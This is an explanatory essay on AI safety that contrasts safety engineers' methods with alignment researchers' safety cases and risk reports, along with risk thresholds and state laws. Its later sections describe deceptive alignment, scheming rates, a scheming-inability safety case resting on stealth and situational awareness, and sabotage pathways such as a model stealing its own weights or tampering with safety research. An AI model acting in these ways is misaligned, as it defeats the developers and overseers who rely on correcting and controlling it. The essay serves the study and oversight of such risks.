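Psychological harm is easier to include because psychologists have ways to measure distress and some laws already cover psychological harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". Psychological harm can also lead to physical harm. Fearnley and colleagues describe Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with National Health Service patients. If Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner, and exhausted clinicians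 make more mistakes.

The boundary is hard to apply to discrimination. Suppose the dose adviser gives patients from one ethnic group too little pain relief. They suffer physically, so this is a safety problem even by the preprint's definition. If scheduling software gives the same patients later appointments, their health may suffer too, but more slowly, and the delay would be only one of many causes.

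The practical argument also applies to extinction caused by AI, which the preprint's definition seems to include because it would be a physical harm. Extinction is at least as speculative as the erosion of democracy and as hard to estimate. Engineers who adopted the definition would still need a policy for grave harms that their methods can't measure.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) had defined AI safety more broadly, to cover everything from social bias to physical accidents. Within about two years, Habli published a broad definition, a narrower one and a paper that didn't choose between them. The two definitions are closer than they look, because the 2024 paper also reserves the specialist methods for physical and psychological harm.

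### Present harm or future catastrophe?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that reckless or malicious people using AI were likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. An essay in Noema that July warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

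Critics can point to people AI has already harmed and to testable remedies. They also suspect that companies would rather debate hypothetical machines than the products they sell.

Some critics add that the predicted dangers have not appeared. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that after 60 years without AI that improves itself or strategically pursues the wrong goals, people should lower their estimate of the chance of near-term catastrophe. But in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weaker evidence against a near-term one than it was, though METR's findings don't show that one is near.

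Those who put catastrophe first reply that people must prevent an irreversible harm before they observe it. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, the way a hospital can learn from an overdose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential threat, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

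How much weight the risk of extinction deserves depends on its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this year means 800,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in a billion chance means eight. We can't tell from experience which estimate is right. Under the rule engineers use for failure-free tests, we would have to survive alongside such systems for about 30,000 years to support even the claim that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000.

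The reply is therefore enough to reject a demand to wait for the first catastrophe. The proposed work still needs an argument that the danger is plausible and that the work would reduce it, because irreversibility is common to every imaginable way for humanity to die out. People may also disagree about values, such as whether extinction is worse than the deaths alone because it prevents future generations from existing.

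### Does one concern displace the other?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how serious they would be.

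People worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction but did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

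The study's title is stronger than its evidence. Reading five headlines is different from being exposed to years of news coverage. Someone filling in a rating scale can also give every danger a high rating, while legislators and funders have limited time and money and may have to choose which dangers to address.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at such choices and found the claim of distraction largely unsupported. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills about deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They accept that some trade-offs exist, for example when a measure that makes training data less biased does nothing about catastrophe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about large-scale risks. Their examples are also too few to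 show what lawmakers would have done otherwise.

Concern about extinction does not seem to dominate AI safety research papers. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. But the review covered peer-reviewed work, and alignment researchers often publish elsewhere. Kasirzadeh worries mainly about public debate, where a focus on extinction can sideline engineers who are fixing today's systems.

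Funding for present concerns has not disappeared either. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten American foundations launched a five-year programme in 2025 covering democracy, education, work, the arts and security. They might have given more or less without the debate about extinction. Finding out would require tracking the same funders over time to see whether their grants for one concern fell as grants for the other rose.

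### Who sets the limit?

A faster morphine rate relieves more pain but stops more patients' breathing. A trial can show how many patients benefit and how many die, but not how many deaths the extra relief is worth. Habli therefore asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, "and given what else". Using the adviser may save the hospital nurses' time, but the patients bear the risk, so Habli wants them, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

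People who count only deaths must still decide whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over time. Suppose a million patients a year depend on one AI medical adviser. Version A kills one of them a year on average. Version B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a faulty update that kills 100 patients in a night. Each patient's risk is one in a million with either version. Risk analysts would say that the individual risk is equal but that B has a higher societal risk, which concerns events with many deaths. A government that especially fears disasters would prefer A.

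Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power, helped found this kind of analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in routine living. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later used the same figure as the highest risk a member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant. It first published its reasoning for public comment in 1988, on the recommendation of the head of a public inquiry into a new reactor.

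| Technology | Who sets the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 1986 policy statement | An accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death |
| Airliners | Aviation regulators, who approve each design | Fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one system |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI, in its 2025 Preparedness Framework | Extra safeguards for models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with no maximum probability |

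Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that acceptable risk should be decided democratically. They follow Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. In their view, AI companies have also taken over deciding what risk is acceptable, encouraged by talk of an arms race with China. They also criticize companies for promising to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability.

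They also reject average human performance as the limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. If nurses set 3 rates in 1,000 dangerously wrong and the adviser only 2, the adviser makes fewer dangerous errors, but they might all fall on children or all happen on the day of an update. The comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing between the two, as long as the hospital also looks at who gets hurt and when.

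Developers have a reasonable case for setting limits themselves, at least for a time. They know their models best, can test them before anyone else has access, and can change a company policy faster than a legislature can change a law. Someone also has to decide on the next release even if no government has acted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the 2023 summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

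There is also a technical argument for basing the companies' limits on what a model can do rather than on the risk it poses. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), consider limits on risk more principled. But because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

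These arguments justify giving developers a large part in the measurements, but not letting a company that profits from a release decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Khlaaf and Myers West make the older industries sound more democratic than they are, since experts at an agency usually set the risk limits. But those experts don't earn money from the reactors they regulate, and elected politicians can overrule them. Amodei has moved in this direction too, proposing in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that governments have the power to block risky training.

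### What the new names changed

Governments have settled part of the argument through the names they choose. Fearnley and Habli report that Britain's AI Safety Institute included psychological effects, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination in its description of safety. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing. Here one concern did displace another, but national security and crime displaced bias more than extinction did.

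In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department presented the change as a break with excessive regulation, although the centre remained responsible for testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 went further by telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but it left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). An agency would have to use the term even for the hospital's dose adviser. Alignment researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking, so a federal report on the dangers of "Super Intelligence" could be about either kind of system.

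### What the state laws leave to developers

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide what was reasonable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* pointed out that a model could be safe under that bill and still fail the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or the reverse.

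California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The legislature decided which harms count by defining a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A dose adviser that killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals would probably fall outside this definition, even if the deaths were preventable. Each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk.

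New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. *The Paypers*, in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). An audit can reveal that a company broke its own rules, but unless the auditor may also judge those rules, a company with a lax threshold for acceptable risk could pass every year.

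Federal standards might give auditors something else to check against. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

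## What happened when alignment researchers borrowed the safety case?

In 2024, alignment researchers began using safety cases to argue that a frontier model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Because they now share a method with safety engineers, the two groups can debate specific documents in detail, but they still disagree about what a safety case is for. The engineers mainly complain that alignment researchers copied the argument at the end of the process without the work that normally comes before it.

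### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) models its framework on failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to look for hazards. A developer describes the system and its setting, lists the disasters it must prevent, and divides the system into parts. The developer then argues that no part is likely to cause one of these disasters, alone or in combination with others, and can use four kinds of argument to do so.

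| Kind | What the developer claims | A possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, because it fails even simplified versions of the necessary tasks | Users may find a method that the testers missed |
| Control | The model could not cause one with the present safeguards around it | A safeguard may have a gap |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but won't, because it consistently behaves as intended | Real use may include rare situations that no test covered |
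| Deference | AI systems at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe | Somebody must first show that those systems deserve trust |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. They rated sixteen examples of such arguments on whether they were already practical, gave strong confidence and would still work for very powerful systems, and no example got full marks on all three.

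They suggested, as an example, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of catastrophe during a "deployment window", after which the developer needs a new assessment. Suppose five developers each run a model at exactly that limit for ten one-year windows, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

although no developer ever exceeded its limit. A regulator using such cases would therefore need a limit on the total as well.

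In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues urged developers to use safety cases in future release decisions, and governments to consider them as a way to check compliance with regulation. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its researchers, often working with outsiders, have since written templates for particular arguments. One is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and another is for arguments that rely on control.

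### What the engineers objected to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) begin with why alignment researchers borrowed the safety case. Both founding papers justify safety cases by pointing out that industries such as nuclear power already use them. That is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the practices that made safety cases useful in those industries, and Feakins and colleagues think developers mostly haven't.

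Their first objection is that frontier safety cases start too late. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Frontier safety cases are mostly written once a model exists, to explain why tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a design is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. The equivalent decisions for a language model include removing information about weapons from its training data and reconsidering a design whose reasoning nobody can read.

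Clymer and colleagues concentrate on release decisions and say only that others could adapt their framework to training. But engineers don't always meet their own standard for safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the Nimrod crash found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

The second objection is that frontier safety cases lack a proper assessment of hazards and risks. Such an assessment would end with a record of who accepted the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues start from disasters that would kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. By the engineers' definition, it is a hazard at any scale, and the severity of the harm affects only the risk. A developer looking only for catastrophes could miss a model's habit of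 agreeing with nurses who enter the wrong patient weight.

Extinction is also hard to fit into the engineers' own risk calculations, because if it counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so no release would meet the rule. To apply it, somebody would first have to give extinction a finite weight or set a limit on its probability.

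Their third objection concerns notation. One template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, while engineers want an argument linking the two. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a hacking test. The result shows that the model can't attack real networks only if the tasks are no harder than real attacks, the testers drew out its full ability, and nobody can improve it after release. Bloomfield and Rushby call the test result a "measured" claim and the conclusion a "useful" one, and want an explicit theory connecting them. Clymer and colleagues list almost exactly these missing steps in their account of inability arguments, so the fault is in how the template applied the idea.

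Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts should argue that a system is dangerous, and that regulators should read this argument alongside the developer's safety case. The worry behind the proposal came from Leveson and the official Nimrod review, so Clymer and colleagues had read engineers' criticism of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But engineers disagree about this too, since Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for "counter-cases", which argue the negative side.

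### Two hazards worked through

Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of safety case they want instead as a diagram. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context. The argument then divides by hazardous event. The first is the model giving people material that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. For each event, the developer must show that it has sufficient controls during development, at release and afterwards.

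They work through the remaining risk from weapons information in three steps:

1. The model learned the information from its training data, which is too large to clean completely.
2. The developer trains the model on human ratings so that it withholds the information, but this training is imperfect.
3. The developer also teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, which reduces the risk further.

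A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. One of these is new, because training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same pattern in aircraft, where engineers who add a fire suppression system must consider what happens if it fails. Recording the new hazard and who accepted it is a clear improvement on a list of passed tests.

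For deceptive alignment, the proposed evidence includes training the model to make its written reasoning more faithful, studying its internal activity for signs that it recognises tests, and having another model oversee it. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest the developer might accept the rest as residual risk.

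The method works better for weapons than for deception. Filtering the training data removes information whether or not the model is deceptive. But a developer that accepts a measured rate of scheming as the remaining risk has to assume that a deceptive model behaves the same way outside the tests. The diagram helps a reviewer find that assumption but gives no new way to check it. It is also only a sketch, with "X%" in place of measurements and only two of many hazards. Like most of the work the paper criticises, its top goal covers only catastrophes.

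### Seven steps before the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby set out where the safety case comes in a traditional project such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the people.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
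7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the assurance case, a broader form of safety case.

Alignment researchers mainly borrowed the eighth step. Even "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to mathematically prove limits on an AI system's behaviour, explicitly covers only the first, fourth and seventh steps.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI developers have reasons for this. The first five steps are hard for a general-purpose model because nobody knows where customers will use it. The sixth and seventh are hard for any trained network because nobody understands in detail how it works. This supports a common objection to the engineers, that their methods assume somebody understands the design, though it applies mostly to the sixth and seventh steps. For example, a hospital can find out that its scales report pounds without knowing anything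 about the network inside its dose adviser.

They also complain that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. They themselves keep the word for harm that a system does to its surroundings, and they warn that "hazard", "risk", "confidence" and "model" also change meaning between communities. Yet they find the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit too narrow, because those focus on extreme dangers from malicious users. Mediocre AI could put people out of work or erode their trust in institutions even if no user is malicious.

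### A published case under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the safety case, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one.

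*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports what six reviewers, including Bloomfield, found in about four person-months of work. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but rejected the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million, falls short of the $1 billion minimum they had set for a severe financial loss.

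A hostile model, unlike these accidents, would have to avoid getting caught, but it may not need to stay hidden for long if a single bad change can do the damage. Better tests of stealth would not fix this part of the argument. A hazard analysis might have exposed the problem before anyone designed the tests, but Google DeepMind published none with the case. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini. Their work supports the critique by Feakins and colleagues, but it also shows a benefit of the borrowed method, because outsiders could find the weak step only after Google DeepMind had written it down.

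### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Some alignment researchers don't want developers to write safety cases, or at least not as their main document. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues that researchers reason badly when asked to show that a model is safe, because they start looking for reasons to believe it, especially if the company would release the model anyway. Greenblatt prefers a risk report, which collects the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. The report need not state how high the risk is.

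Greenblatt considers the reply that developers should have to prove safety and stop if they can't. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt, intentionally or not, echoes an old engineering complaint about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a rubber stamp. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, much as Greenblatt wants. That answers the objection in principle, but Greenblatt still has reason to worry about what companies would do in practice, because the Nimrod's safety case went wrong in an industry with long experience of the method.

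*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The engineers' own usage is less strict, since Feakins and colleagues accept arguments without numbers.

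Bowman's team had planned three separate arguments, much like those from inability, trustworthiness and control, but none was strong enough. The models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The team found no sign of lasting hostile aims but couldn't rule out rare lapses, and no developer had all the infrastructure for a convincing control argument. So the team listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research, and argued separately that each was unlikely.

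This is much closer to engineering practice because the argument starts from ways that harm could happen. The team also spent months asking who would notice strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Engineers who use STPA ask similar questions about a control structure, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to frontier AI.

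The work also changed Anthropic's plans. The team discovered that a neglected problem with file permissions mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. But the report appeared in late October 2025, and its main model, Claude Opus 4, had been released in May. The analysis could still improve safeguards and later models, but Feakins and colleagues would point out that it came too late to affect that release.

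### What developers publish in 2026

Anthropic has since made such reports routine. Its first Risk Report covering its AI systems as a whole came out in February 2026, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. The update includes sections on monitoring the training process, which partly addresses the complaint that these documents ignore development. Outsiders also review some of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

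The next company-wide report, in August, showed why engineers keep checking their assumptions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on itself and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". An engineer can't tell from those words how much the risk has grown.

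Google DeepMind kept the engineers' term "safety case". According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows no broad release until an internal body approves a documented safety case. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also did a rough form of the risk assessment that engineers ask for, estimating possible harm from weapons. It called the estimates highly uncertain because it lacked historical data, and used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.

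The table compares the two most detailed examples with what an engineer would look for.

| What an engineer looks for | Google DeepMind's scheming case | Anthropic's pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its setting | "Internal deployment", with few details | Models in actual use, with the monitoring around them |
| Ways that harm could happen | No hazard analysis published | Nine pathways |
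| An explicit argument | Yes, in a clear structure | A couple of pages for each pathway |
| Independent review | By outsiders with limited help from the company | By METR, with an extended, unredacted version |
| Effect on the design | Not shown | Changed plans for later safeguards |

An engineer would probably call both documents incomplete, since neither covers a system from first design to retirement. But Anthropic's comes closer to a safety case, even though the company avoided calling it one.

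Third parties have also begun to write reports themselves, which Greenblatt considers the ideal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the companies' participation.

### A safety case that nobody understands

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that haste and AI-written documents now weaken that evidence. The dose adviser's manufacturer could send a hospital director a fluent safety case that nobody at the company can explain.

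They propose that whoever makes the decision should also write a short case about their own understanding of the safety argument, with evidence that they can explain it, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The case would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. An assessor might ask the director what would happen to the argument if the manufacturer retrained the model. A director who could only point to the document's conclusion would not be ready to approve the adviser.

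Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would benefit from including a safety case for the agent in its own safety argument, but frontier developers don't currently supply these to customers. The trial showed that people could apply the method, but not that it improves decisions, because nobody has yet used the proposed tests on a real decision-maker.

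### Which of these disagreements are verbal?

| Point of friction | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Threat model" or "hazardous event" | Verbal | Feakins and colleagues treat the terms as roughly equivalent |
| "Safety case" or "risk report" | Partly verbal | Both can present evidence of danger, but only a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough |
| Starting before or after training | Method | Analysis after training comes too late to change how developers trained the model |
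| Test results without a connecting argument | Method | The same results can support a weak conclusion and fail to support a strong one |
| Catastrophes only, or smaller harms too | Values | People can agree on every probability and still set different priorities |
| Whether writing a safety case biases its writers | Fact | Researchers could measure it |
| Whether anyone can assure a model that nobody understands | Fact and method | The answer depends on how much protection the surrounding system can give |

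To test Greenblatt's claim about bias, researchers could give 20 teams the same file of evidence about a model, with ten serious flaws hidden in it, and ask half the teams for a safety case and half for a risk report. If the safety case teams reported four flaws on average and the risk report teams reported seven, Greenblatt would have a strong argument for changing the format.

Such a result would not show what should happen when the evidence is thin. If developers must make a safety case, a developer that can't show its model is safe has to wait. If they only have to report risks, they can go ahead unless somebody finds compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt and the engineers both want developers to bear the burden of proof, but Greenblatt doubts that a failed safety case would make a company stop. In the older industries, a regulator can refuse permission, whatever the company thinks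 of its own argument.
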